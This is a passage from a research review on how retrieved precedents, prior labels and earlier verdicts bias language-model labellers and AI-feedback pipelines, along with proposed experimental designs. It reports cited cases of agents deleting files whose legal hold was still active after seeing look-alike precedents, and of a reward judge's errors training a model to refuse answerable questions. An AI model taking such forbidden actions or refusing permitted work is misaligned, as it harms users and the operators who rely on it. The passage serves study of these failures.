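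The difference most likely arose because the warning stopped GPT-4.1 from using the earlier answer but not from reacting to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. With the warning, the summary's score no longer depended on whether the prior score was high or low, but it was still lower than with no prior score. A general suspicion of error can lower a score, but it gives a model no basis for choosing among three labels, and on Llama's errors the revision note alone made almost no difference. Most of the harm in the compliance task should therefore disappear if the model ignores the earlier label. This explanation fits the results, but a single summary is too little evidence to confirm it.

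Step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 correct more of Llama's errors, even when it was shown the wrong label. But showing the label reduced corrections by 14.4 points with the analysis, compared with 10.4 with the original prompt, and the analysis made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the samples that Llama had labelled correctly. On the summary, the analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points and nearly doubled the influence of the prior score's value. Perhaps GPT-4.1 used the extra steps to justify the score it had been shown.

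Other work also gives little reason to rely on longer reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models short business decisions, some containing an irrelevant number. The number pulled their answers towards it by about 16% of the scale on average, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the pull. However, the models reasoned only a modest amount. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged at most 620 tokens (word fragments) per answer.

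Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the pull on all five test questions, but only by about a tenth, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). In the refund study, written reasoning cut DeepSeek's label effect by about a third. A developer would therefore need to test such remedies on their own task and model.

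Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier decision out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows. This is easy for the item's own label, which the system can store without showing it to the new judge. A precedent-based system can't follow the advice completely, because it works by showing the judge earlier decisions.

### A run of earlier verdicts

Seeing earlier decisions about other items can change a model's verdict, even when those decisions are correct. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals. Each test item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 questions and answers on the same subject, with the answers mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

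Earlier answers changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons, though some of those changes were probably noise because each verdict came from only ten runs. The average shift was 13.5 points on items where the model had been most uncertain and 4.1 points on items where it had always given the same answer. Showing the model five earlier answers had about as much effect as showing it 50.

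The earlier judgments mattered much more than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced them with 50 trivia questions, GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts on code shifted by about 5 points, compared with 30 points after an even mix of approvals and rejections.

The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", strongest after a run of "no" answers. But the published formula measures how much more often a model gives the answer that dominated the conversation, and the result was negative after mostly-"no" conversations. That would mean the models said "no" less often.

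The results of a separate test are consistent with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B began with a 13% to 14% probability of answering "yes" about the code, and this rose after conversations of mostly "no" answers and after conversations of mostly "yes" answers. A run of bad code may have made the next piece look better, much as weak complaints made a refund request look stronger in the refund study. But this doesn't explain why mostly "yes" conversations also raised the probability. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the earlier answers from the effect of the earlier code, because conversations full of "no" answers were also full of bad code.

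Temkit's main advice is to judge each item in a fresh conversation. Retrieval partly undermines this because it puts past decisions before the new item. Balancing the retrieved labels may not help much, because an even mix of earlier answers shifted verdicts by 10.1 points, almost as much as the 11.3-point shift after conversations with mostly "no" answers.

### Errors that a model can check

An earlier answer has the most influence when the model has little other information. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an extreme example with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When a misleading number came before a general-knowledge question, the model typically ignored it and answered from its training. When the question was about a quantity the researchers had invented, the number was the only clue available, and the model typically gave that number or one close to it.

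Newer models show a similar pattern on realistic work. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on material that other people or models had supposedly prepared. In one task, the models wrote rulings on US Supreme Court cases after reading arguments in which one lawyer misstated a fact about the proceedings. The correct fact was in the case record, and only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error.

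In another task, the models decided whether to accept conference papers. They saw three vague reviews that opposed the paper's historical decision and one specific review that supported it. Claude Opus 5 followed the vague majority on 20% of papers and GLM-5.3 on 71%. Some of these decisions reflected the model's own opinion of the paper, since the models sometimes reached the same decision from the paper alone. Adding the reviews raised the rate of that decision by 17 percentage points on average and by 47 points for GLM-5.3, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 5.

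When Xie and colleagues reminded the models of their duty to weigh the arguments, the models followed the vague majority on 28% of papers instead of 48%. But the reminder also made them less likely to follow a majority that gave specific reasons (91% instead of 99%), so some of the change came from a general reluctance to follow the reviewers.

A strong model may notice that a precedent is mislabelled if the policy plainly contradicts the label. But when the policy can be read two ways, the model has no record to check the label against, so the wrong label is more like a vague review than a misstated fact. Developers most want precedents to help with these ambiguous cases.

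### When new labels become precedents

A case store needs new cases, and the cheapest source is the system's own decisions. Its mistakes can then become precedents for further mistakes. Suppose that a labeller copies the nearest precedent on half of all items and decides the others alone, with an error rate of 10%. Suppose also that the correct label for a precedent is wrong for the new item 5% of the time, because the two differ in some important detail. With two possible labels and independent errors, the labeller's error rate depends on *e*, the share of stored labels that are wrong:

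new error rate = 0.5 × (*e* + 0.05 − 0.1*e*) + 0.5 × 0.10

If people have corrected every stored label, *e* is zero and the labeller is wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 10% without precedents. But if the system then replaces the store with its own labels, the error rate rises to 10.9% in the next round, 12.4% in the one after, and eventually about 13.6%, which is worse than using no precedents. A filter that removed half of the wrong labels before storage would hold the error rate at about 9.8%, barely better than using no precedents.

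*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines this loop in AI agents that store completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. It found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the paper calls "experience-following". This pattern lets an agent reuse good work, but it also spreads errors.

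They tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one sorted network traffic into 34 types, mostly kinds of attack. Each began with a small store of examples. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules for adding its own work to that store.

| What entered the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
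|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything made the hospital and driving agents worse than storing nothing new. To see whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues ran a version of the driving agent in which they replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent that stored everything fell further behind this error-free version over time, as did the agent that relied on a language model's approval. The agent with the strict filter started behind but caught up.

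The network agent's task is the closest to labelling, but the evidence there is much weaker. Out of 1,200 decisions, the agent got three fewer right (0.25 percentage points) when it stored everything and about 37 more right with the strict filter. Errors may spread less when the output is a short label, or the small effect may be specific to this task.

The language-model filter was also poor on this task. It let 983 of the agent's 1,200 answers into the store, although only about 728 of the 1,200 were correct, so at least 255 of the new precedents were wrong. The strict filter let in no wrong labels because Xiong and colleagues simulated it with the answer key. They describe it as human evaluation, but real moderators would make mistakes.

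A bad filter did more harm when the researchers also used it to delete stored cases that had often been followed by poor results. With the answer key as the judge, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.33% to 67.67%. With the language model as the judge, it fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, probably because the model sometimes discarded useful cases.

An older experiment on a labelling task shows a larger benefit from filtering. In *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), three inexpensive models chose among 49 diagnoses for each of 1,764 patient profiles and were told after each answer whether it was right. Average accuracy was 52.85% without stored cases and 54.02% when the store kept every past answer, marked right or wrong, and the models saw the few most similar ones. It was 70.56% when the store kept only the right answers.

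Removing wrong answers worked better than marking them as wrong. Part of the gain probably came from the freed space, since every retrieved case now showed a correct diagnosis. The system also got immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which is rarely possible when applying an ambiguous policy.

### Errors that survive a correction

Deleting a bad precedent doesn't correct the labels it has already influenced. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can return after deletion when agents also write down general rules. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the agent stores a record of the action, and it later derives the same rule from that record, even if someone has deleted the original.

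In an AI feedback system, a model might conclude from a few past removals that the policy bans all swearing. Moderators could delete that rule, but the posts removed under it would stay in the case store and could lead the model to the same conclusion again.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored such guidance with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. Discarding it raised success rates in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. They have only correlational evidence that old errors produced new faulty rules, so other drawbacks of stored guidance may explain some of the gain.

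*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in conversations with models that had long-term memory. Some errors remained in memory even when the models' answers no longer showed them, and repairing the memory updates worked better than repairing only the later questions that the error had affected. Spot checks of recent labels could therefore miss a bad precedent in the store until it is retrieved for a similar item.

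Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw partly guards against this loop, since new decisions can't serve as precedents until moderators have audited them. Lu and colleagues also keep a history of label revisions. To undo the effects of a bad precedent, a system would also need to record which cases the labeller saw before each decision. Moderators who overturned a precedent could then find the later labels it may have influenced and review them with the old labels hidden.

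## Telling a shared reading from copied rulings

Labellers who share a reading of the text should behave differently from labellers who copy the same rulings when a precedent is wrong, when the text changes or when the precedents are removed. Researchers can create each situation, but no published study seems to combine all three. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) came closest by switching the written definitions and the labels on retrieved examples separately.

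### Items the text settles and items it leaves open

People who have not seen the precedents should first judge every item from the principle text alone. If they conclude that the text settles an item, their answer becomes the reference label, and a labeller who follows a precedent to a different answer has made an error.

When a policy's text leaves the right label for an item open, following a precedent may be a legitimate way to coordinate. Suppose a policy bans "graphic images" without mentioning medicine, and someone posts a photo of an operation. A moderator could defend either removing or keeping it, but would find it harder to defend removing one such photo and keeping the next. Researchers should therefore score open items on agreement and use accuracy only for settled ones.

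*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorts items quickly by treating a text as clear if two people give it the same label, and then scores models against a third person. But two readers who guess on a yes/no item will agree half the time, while five will all agree only one time in 16. Readers can also agree because they share an assumption that the text doesn't contain. It would help to ask them whether the text settles the item and which sentence does so.

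Some open items only need clearer wording. In the same study, a revised codebook (the written instructions for annotators) raised agreement between people from about 0.27 to 0.64 on one task, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit that separates fixable defects in a codebook from model errors, doubtful reference labels and judgments that the codebook doesn't specify. Precedents have the strongest claim to authority over these unspecified judgments.

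The precedents also need to be sorted into clear and open cases. In the refund study, most of the requests were open but the precedents were clear, so a model that followed a flipped label was applying an obvious mistake to a new request rather than choosing between two reasonable readings.

### What each condition rules out

Every item should appear in every condition, with the same model and the same instructions.

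| What the labeller sees | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| Text only | Gives the accuracy and agreement that precedents must improve on |
| Text and similar cases, correctly labelled | Shows the most that precedents can help |
| Text and the same cases, wrongly labelled | Shows whether the labeller follows labels against the text |
| Text and the same cases, unlabelled | Shows whether the facts alone change decisions |
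| Text and unrelated cases, with the same mix of labels | Rules out effects of a longer prompt or of the label mix |
| Nothing: a program copies the nearest cases' label | Shows how much accuracy needs no reading of the text |

The label effect from the refund study is the gap between the two conditions that differ only in their labels. The instructions should say that the text overrides the precedents, because a labeller told to treat precedents as binding is just following instructions when it copies a wrong one. Researchers should also record whether each precedent's label is right for the precedent itself and whether it is right for the new item.

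Mishra and colleagues' results show why the copying program matters. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Its F1 was 0.548 with the written definitions and 0.774 when it also saw the 20 most similar labelled reports. A program that took the most common label among the same 20 reports achieved 93% of the gain, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the examples taught the model to apply the definitions. On sentences from party manifestos, examples raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.551, and the program achieved 75% of the gain.

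Once the model had the examples, removing the definitions slightly raised its scores, to 0.778 on the violence reports and 0.555 on the manifestos. Randomly chosen examples lowered scores in all 12 comparisons, so the benefit came from using similar cases, not just from having examples.

A model that matches a copying program's accuracy may not be copying, since it could reach the same answers by reading. Comparing their answers item by item is more informative, especially where the nearest cases have conflicting labels. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and a copying program usually gave the same answer even on such items. Mishra and colleagues found that the language models had their largest advantage over copying where the leading labels had similar support. A tougher copying baseline would also ignore weak matches, as Lu and colleagues' CaseLaw does.

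A model that doesn't follow wrong labels may be ignoring the cases. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) distinguishes between staying accurate when examples are added and learning from those examples. Some image models became much less accurate as correctly labelled examples accumulated, with Qwen2-VL-2B falling from 94% to 38% on a task with four categories. Others kept their accuracy but could not learn an unfamiliar rule from the examples. Rostami tested this with invented concepts, which the models could not have learned in training.

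An experiment on precedents could include a similar check. The text might leave open whether "graphic images" covers medical photos, while the cases consistently allow photos of human surgery and remove those of animal surgery. A labeller who ignores the cases could not know this convention.

### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose the text determines the correct label for 200 yes/no items. A retriever finds one precedent for each item, and the precedent's label is right for 160 items and wrong for 40. Systems B and C receive both the text and the precedent. Every system labels each item five times, for 1,000 decisions per system.

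| System | Accuracy, right precedent (160 items) | Accuracy, wrong precedent (40 items) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 75% | 75% | 75.0% |
| Copying program | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| System B | 94% | 25% | 80.2% |
| System C | 84% | 74% | 82.0% |

B and C both improve on the text alone by several points, and their figures in the last column are similar. But B gains 152 correct decisions where the precedent is right and loses 100 where the precedent is wrong, so its improvement comes with many copied errors. C gains 72 and loses two.

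Simple copying can account for most of B's results. If a labeller copies the precedent on a share *c* of decisions and is otherwise right 75% of the time, then:

accuracy with right precedents = 0.75 + 0.25*c*

accuracy with wrong precedents = 0.75 − 0.75*c*

Copying on two thirds of decisions gives 92% accuracy with correct precedents and 25% with wrong ones, which is close to B. Copying would produce C's 84% with correct precedents only if *c* were 0.36, and accuracy with wrong precedents would then fall to 48%. C's actual accuracy with wrong precedents is 74%, so copying alone can't explain its results.

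The overall scores also depend on how accurate the precedents in the case store are. If 90% of the precedents were right instead of 80%, B would score 87.1% and C 83.0%, although neither system had changed. If fewer than about 72% were right, B would do worse than the text alone. A test on a carefully cleaned store could therefore lead a developer to choose the system that copies.

C's results don't prove that it has learned a better reading. The facts of the cases might instead have prompted it to check each item more carefully, and the unlabelled condition would help to show whether they did. Forty items are also too few to show that wrong precedents don't harm C. If a system usually gives an item the same label all five times, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Giving every item both a right and a wrong precedent, in separate runs, would provide 200 items for each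 comparison.

### Editing the principle while keeping the cases

A change of policy shows which labellers are repeating old decisions, as with Xiaohongshu's new exceptions. Researchers can create such a change by adding an exemption to the principle while leaving the precedents and their labels alone. Blind readers then decide which items the edit affects.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to train a small moderation model. They wrote contradictory policies and labelled the same posts under each. A post might violate a broad hate-speech policy but be acceptable under one that banned only threats against a few groups, so the model couldn't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like. They wrote five policies for each of seven subjects, ranging from permissive to strict, and for some subjects they added smaller changes, such as removing one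 protected group.

Their method needs policies that people apply in the same way, which they define as an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers. On posts and policies held back from training, the model's F1 was 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, but only 0.73 for harassment. The model had no retrieved precedents, so these results don't show whether it would follow a new policy when shown old decisions.

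Mishra and colleagues tested that conflict. In one version, they gave every written definition a different category name while the retrieved examples kept their old labels. Mistral's average F1 against the new definitions was 0.021 to 0.025, depending on the dataset. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, average F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. The model could apply the new scheme, but it almost never did while the examples contradicted it.

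Swapping names is an extreme edit because it can attach the definition of a rally to the word "march". Even without examples, Mistral followed the new definitions on only 11% of news reports about protests and kept to the original meanings on 56%. Adding an exemption would be a fairer test because the words would keep their ordinary meanings. Both models in this part of the study, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, are also old, and the refund study suggests that some newer models follow labels much less.

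The edit has to change the right answer for enough items. When Majumdar and colleagues added detail to their Bluesky policy in stages, about 95% of Gemma's decisions on random posts and 96% of Qwen's stayed the same throughout. As with Xiaohongshu's policy change, researchers should score the affected items separately.

Experimenters should also try a rewording that keeps the meaning, since any change in labels would then be an error. Chakrabarti and colleagues used such rewordings to find unclear passages in their drafts. The prompt should state that the precedents predate the edit, because a careful labeller could otherwise take them as evidence of what the new text means.

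### Changing one decisive fact

Researchers can also change the new item while keeping the text and the precedent the same. The Airbnb policy in the refund study requires guests to report a problem within 72 hours. Suppose two guests have no hot water and make identical requests, except that one reports the problem on the first day and the other reports it three weeks after checkout. Both requests retrieve the same precedent, an approved refund for a stay without hot water. The first guest should get a refund and the second should not.

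Scoring such items in pairs makes copying easy to see. A labeller that copies the precedent gets one request in each pair right, so it scores 50% on individual requests but 0% on pairs. Flipping a coin would get both requests right 25% of the time. The test also needs pairs that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the guest's home town, to catch labellers that change their answer whenever they notice a difference.

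This test can reveal errors caused by correct precedents. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that carry out requests such as deleting old files. In some runs, the agent came across a file it was allowed to delete because the legal hold had ended, and later a file whose hold was still active. In the comparison runs, the earlier file was ordinary.

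In the worst-affected model, 94.5% of runs had no violation after an ordinary file, compared with 47.1% after the look-alike. The share fell in all 13 models, though by less than two percentage points in two of them. Every earlier decision in such a run could be correct, so checking past labels would not have revealed the problem.

Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model the researchers tested this way. So it seems the agents could apply the rule but did not check the fact it depended on. Their precedents were their own recent decisions, not retrieved cases, and the main tests ran with reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may be different with a case store.

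### Withdrawing the cases

People who have learned a reading of the text from precedents should be able to apply it without seeing the precedents. To test this, one group of annotators could label with the text and precedents for a few weeks, while another labelled the same items with the text alone. Both groups would then label new items with the text alone. The second group is necessary because practice changes how people label, as Markiewicz and colleagues found. In Case Law Grounding, participants gave their own verdicts right after marking the cases, so the study can't show what they would have remembered later.

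The new items should fall under the same part of the principle as the old cases but look different. If the old cases were all photos of surgery, the new items might be drawings or written descriptions of it. Annotators who remember only that surgery photos are allowed will have less basis for judging the new items than those who understand why the photos are allowed.

A language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so withdrawing its cases recreates the text-only condition. Researchers could instead have the model write a short note on how the cases interpret the principle, then give a fresh copy the text and the note without the cases. If that copy labels new items more faithfully than it would with the text alone, the note must have contained some useful interpretation. Researchers could compare these results with those from notes based on wrongly labelled cases.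 If those notes lead several models to the same wrong answers, the models share an unfaithful reading.

Examples may add little to a good definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a criterion a model can recover from a written message. The average was 0.046 bits with the name and definition alone and 0.048 bits with labelled examples added. But the selection method supplied no examples for 131 of the 236 criteria, so this average understates what examples could add where they were available. Examples chosen in other ways did no better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label.

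### Repeating fixed items over months

None of these tests measures drift over time. To measure it, researchers need to give the labellers the same set of items every month and after every model update, both with and without precedents. They must keep these items out of the case store, or the system will look up its earlier answers.

Each round should include several runs, because a close call can change without any drift. Suppose a labeller removes an item with probability *p*₁ in January and *p*₂ in June. Then:

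disagreement between months = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)

average disagreement within a month = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

Subtracting the average disagreement within each month from the disagreement between months leaves (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the labeller's removal rates for an item in the two months. The result is zero if the rate hasn't changed. An item that the labeller removes half the time in both months produces 50% disagreement between them, but no drift. If the removal rate falls from 90% to 10%, disagreement is 82% between months and 18% within them, a difference of 64 percentage points.

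Comparing a system that has a frozen case store with one whose store keeps growing would help to show why labels shift. If they shift only with the growing store, the new precedents are probably responsible. If they also shift with the frozen store, the model or the people must have changed.

Stable labels can still be wrong, so blind readers should check the settled items again at the end, particularly those whose labels have diverged between the two conditions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* recommends repeating its tests whenever the model changes, because the effects differed so much within one model family.

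### Stronger cases and weaker cases

The rule that a side which won one case must also win any case where its position is at least as strong provides a consistency check that needs no reference labels. The philosopher John Horty's model of this rule describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, states the condition precisely. Let *P* be the precedent's factors for the winning side and *C* its factors for the losing side, and let *P*′ and *C*′ be the new case's factors for the same two sides. The precedent forces the outcome if:

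*P* ⊆ *P*′ and *C*′ ⊆ *C*

In words, the new case has every factor that helped the winner, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.

Prakken's example is a company that sues over a stolen trade secret. The company won an earlier case in which it had taken security measures and the defendant had deceived it, even though it had disclosed the secret to outsiders and the information was available elsewhere. In a new case, the facts are the same except that the defendant also bribed an employee and the information was not available elsewhere. Both differences favor the company, so it must win again.

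In another case, the defendant bribed an employee but didn't deceive the company, and anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. A judge could rule either way without contradicting the precedent, because one factor favoring the company is missing and a new one favors the defendant.

A second version of the model includes the court's reasons. If the court said that deception alone outweighed the defendant's factors, a company that was deceived but took no security measures must also win, as long as the defendant has no new factors. A precedent with a stated reason therefore settles more cases than one with only a label.

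To apply the check to AI feedback, researchers would list the factors in each item, find every pair where the decision on one item determines the decision on the other, and count the contradictions. *IDEA* (2026) applies a related test to language models' estimates of how likely an outcome is. Across 7,680 pairs in which one situation had all the other's favourable factors plus more, the models rated the outcome at least as likely in the stronger situation 87.6% of the time.

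The hardest part is choosing the factors. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, note that one factor can outweigh several and that judges rarely state factors explicitly. A factor can also be present to different degrees. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) answers the criticism that some versions of the model give wrong outcomes because they ignore how strongly the facts establish a factor. For example, hot water that lasts ten minutes and hot water that lasts two might both count as "hot water runs out", although the second is a much better reason for a refund.

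Labels can pass the check without being faithful, because consistency can require a labeller to repeat an earlier mistake. The check also misses labellers who stretch a precedent too far. If a labeller rules for a company because its case resembles an earlier one, even though the new case lacks the earlier one's deception, the ruling doesn't contradict the precedent. The decisive-fact test can catch that error because it has a correct answer for both items.

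### Near-copies in the case store

A search for similar cases may return the new item itself or a near-copy. A high score then mostly shows that the system can look up an old answer. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) reports this problem in a tool that suggests sentences from past judgments to UK judges. The results with the highest similarity scores often repeated the judge's own sentence almost word for word. The version of the tool that an expert liked best had a lower average similarity score than another version. The paper recommends detecting near-copies and telling the user about them.

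Mishra and colleagues removed any stored text that also appeared among their test items, including 48 reports from the final test on political violence. They also found identical texts with conflicting labels in the training data, 40 of them among the protest reports. Researchers can use such pairs to estimate how unreliable the stored labels are without any extra labeling.

Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-copies, which can differ by a single word. Researchers should report results separately for near-copies, cases that raise the same question with different facts, and distant cases. In the refund study, DeepSeek's label effect was large with near-copies and small with cases borrowed from another request, so an average would depend mostly on how many near-copies the store held. Researchers should still keep near-copies that differ in a decisive fact, because those are the hardest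 tests.

### How much evidence the items provide

Labelling 200 items five times gives fewer than 1,000 independent observations, because repeated labels for one item tend to match and items under the same policy share its wording and difficulties. If each policy has *m* items whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of items is roughly the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 200 items spread over ten policies, *m* is 20, so a correlation of 0.2 gives 200/4.8, or about 42 effective items.

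Bootstrap resampling can take this into account. The researchers randomly draw policies from their set, allowing repeats, then draw items within each chosen policy in the same way. They keep all the results for an item together, recalculate the difference between conditions, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. For their fine-tuning experiment, Mishra and colleagues drew sets of reassigned definitions and then documents within them, 5,000 times. If one mislabelled precedent is retrieved for many items, those items should also be resampled together, because their errors have the same source.

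No resampling method can make up for having very few policies. Adding 100 items under a new policy will usually give more evidence about whether a result generalises than adding 100 under an old one.

### Models trained on the labels

AI feedback matters mainly because models learn from it, but no published study seems to have compared a model trained on precedent-assisted labels with one trained on labels made from the text alone. The nearest evidence comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues, who trained small agents to imitate a larger model's decisions. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B avoided violations in 73.3% of the runs that contained a look-alike precedent. This rose to 100% after it learned from a teacher that precedents barely affected, but fell to 36.5% after it learned from a teacher that precedents strongly affected. Students of the second teacher also broke the rule when there was no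 look-alike, so they had learned the wrong decisions and not just a habit of following precedents.

Those agents copied a teacher's actions directly, but AI feedback often works through rewards. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined what a model picks up from a judge that rewards its answers. They trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge rewarded answers it accepted, and the researchers then tested the models on new questions.

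When the judge rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, the trained models memorised the individual mistakes without learning anything general from them. On the training questions, 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers were ones the judge rewarded. On new questions the figure was 35% to 36%, which is what chance would produce.

A judge's errors on a few training questions can affect many new questions of the same kind. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When the judge accepted all 12 answers, the trained model refused to answer 5% of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the judge rejected all 12, the trained model refused 90%. The verdicts on the rest of the 750 training questions were the same in both cases. The model's overall refusal rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer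 who tracked only that rate would have missed the problem.

Copied precedents are likely to produce errors of this second type, because retrieval spreads a wrong label to similar items. Two sets of labels could therefore have the same accuracy and still train very different models. In the worked example, B's errors would probably do more damage than the same number scattered at random. This is a prediction, because Yue and Vance studied factual questions, and their one test on a task about refusing requests was inconclusive.

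Training can also make a model keep to old decisions. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the original human labels and then reassigned the label definitions. On all three datasets, both models kept to the original meanings more than they had before fine-tuning, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Their use of the new definitions clearly improved in only one of the six comparisons. A developer can delete a bad precedent from a case store, but removing its influence from a trained model would probably take more training.

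Researchers could test precedents directly by training a separate copy of one model on the labels from each condition. They would train one more copy on labels with as many errors as the precedent-assisted set, but placed at random. Blind readers would then score each model's outputs on new items without consulting precedents, and report the scores separately for each kind of item. If the model trained on precedent-assisted labels does worse than the one trained on random errors, and it fails on the kinds of item that the bad precedents covered, it has learned the copied rulings.
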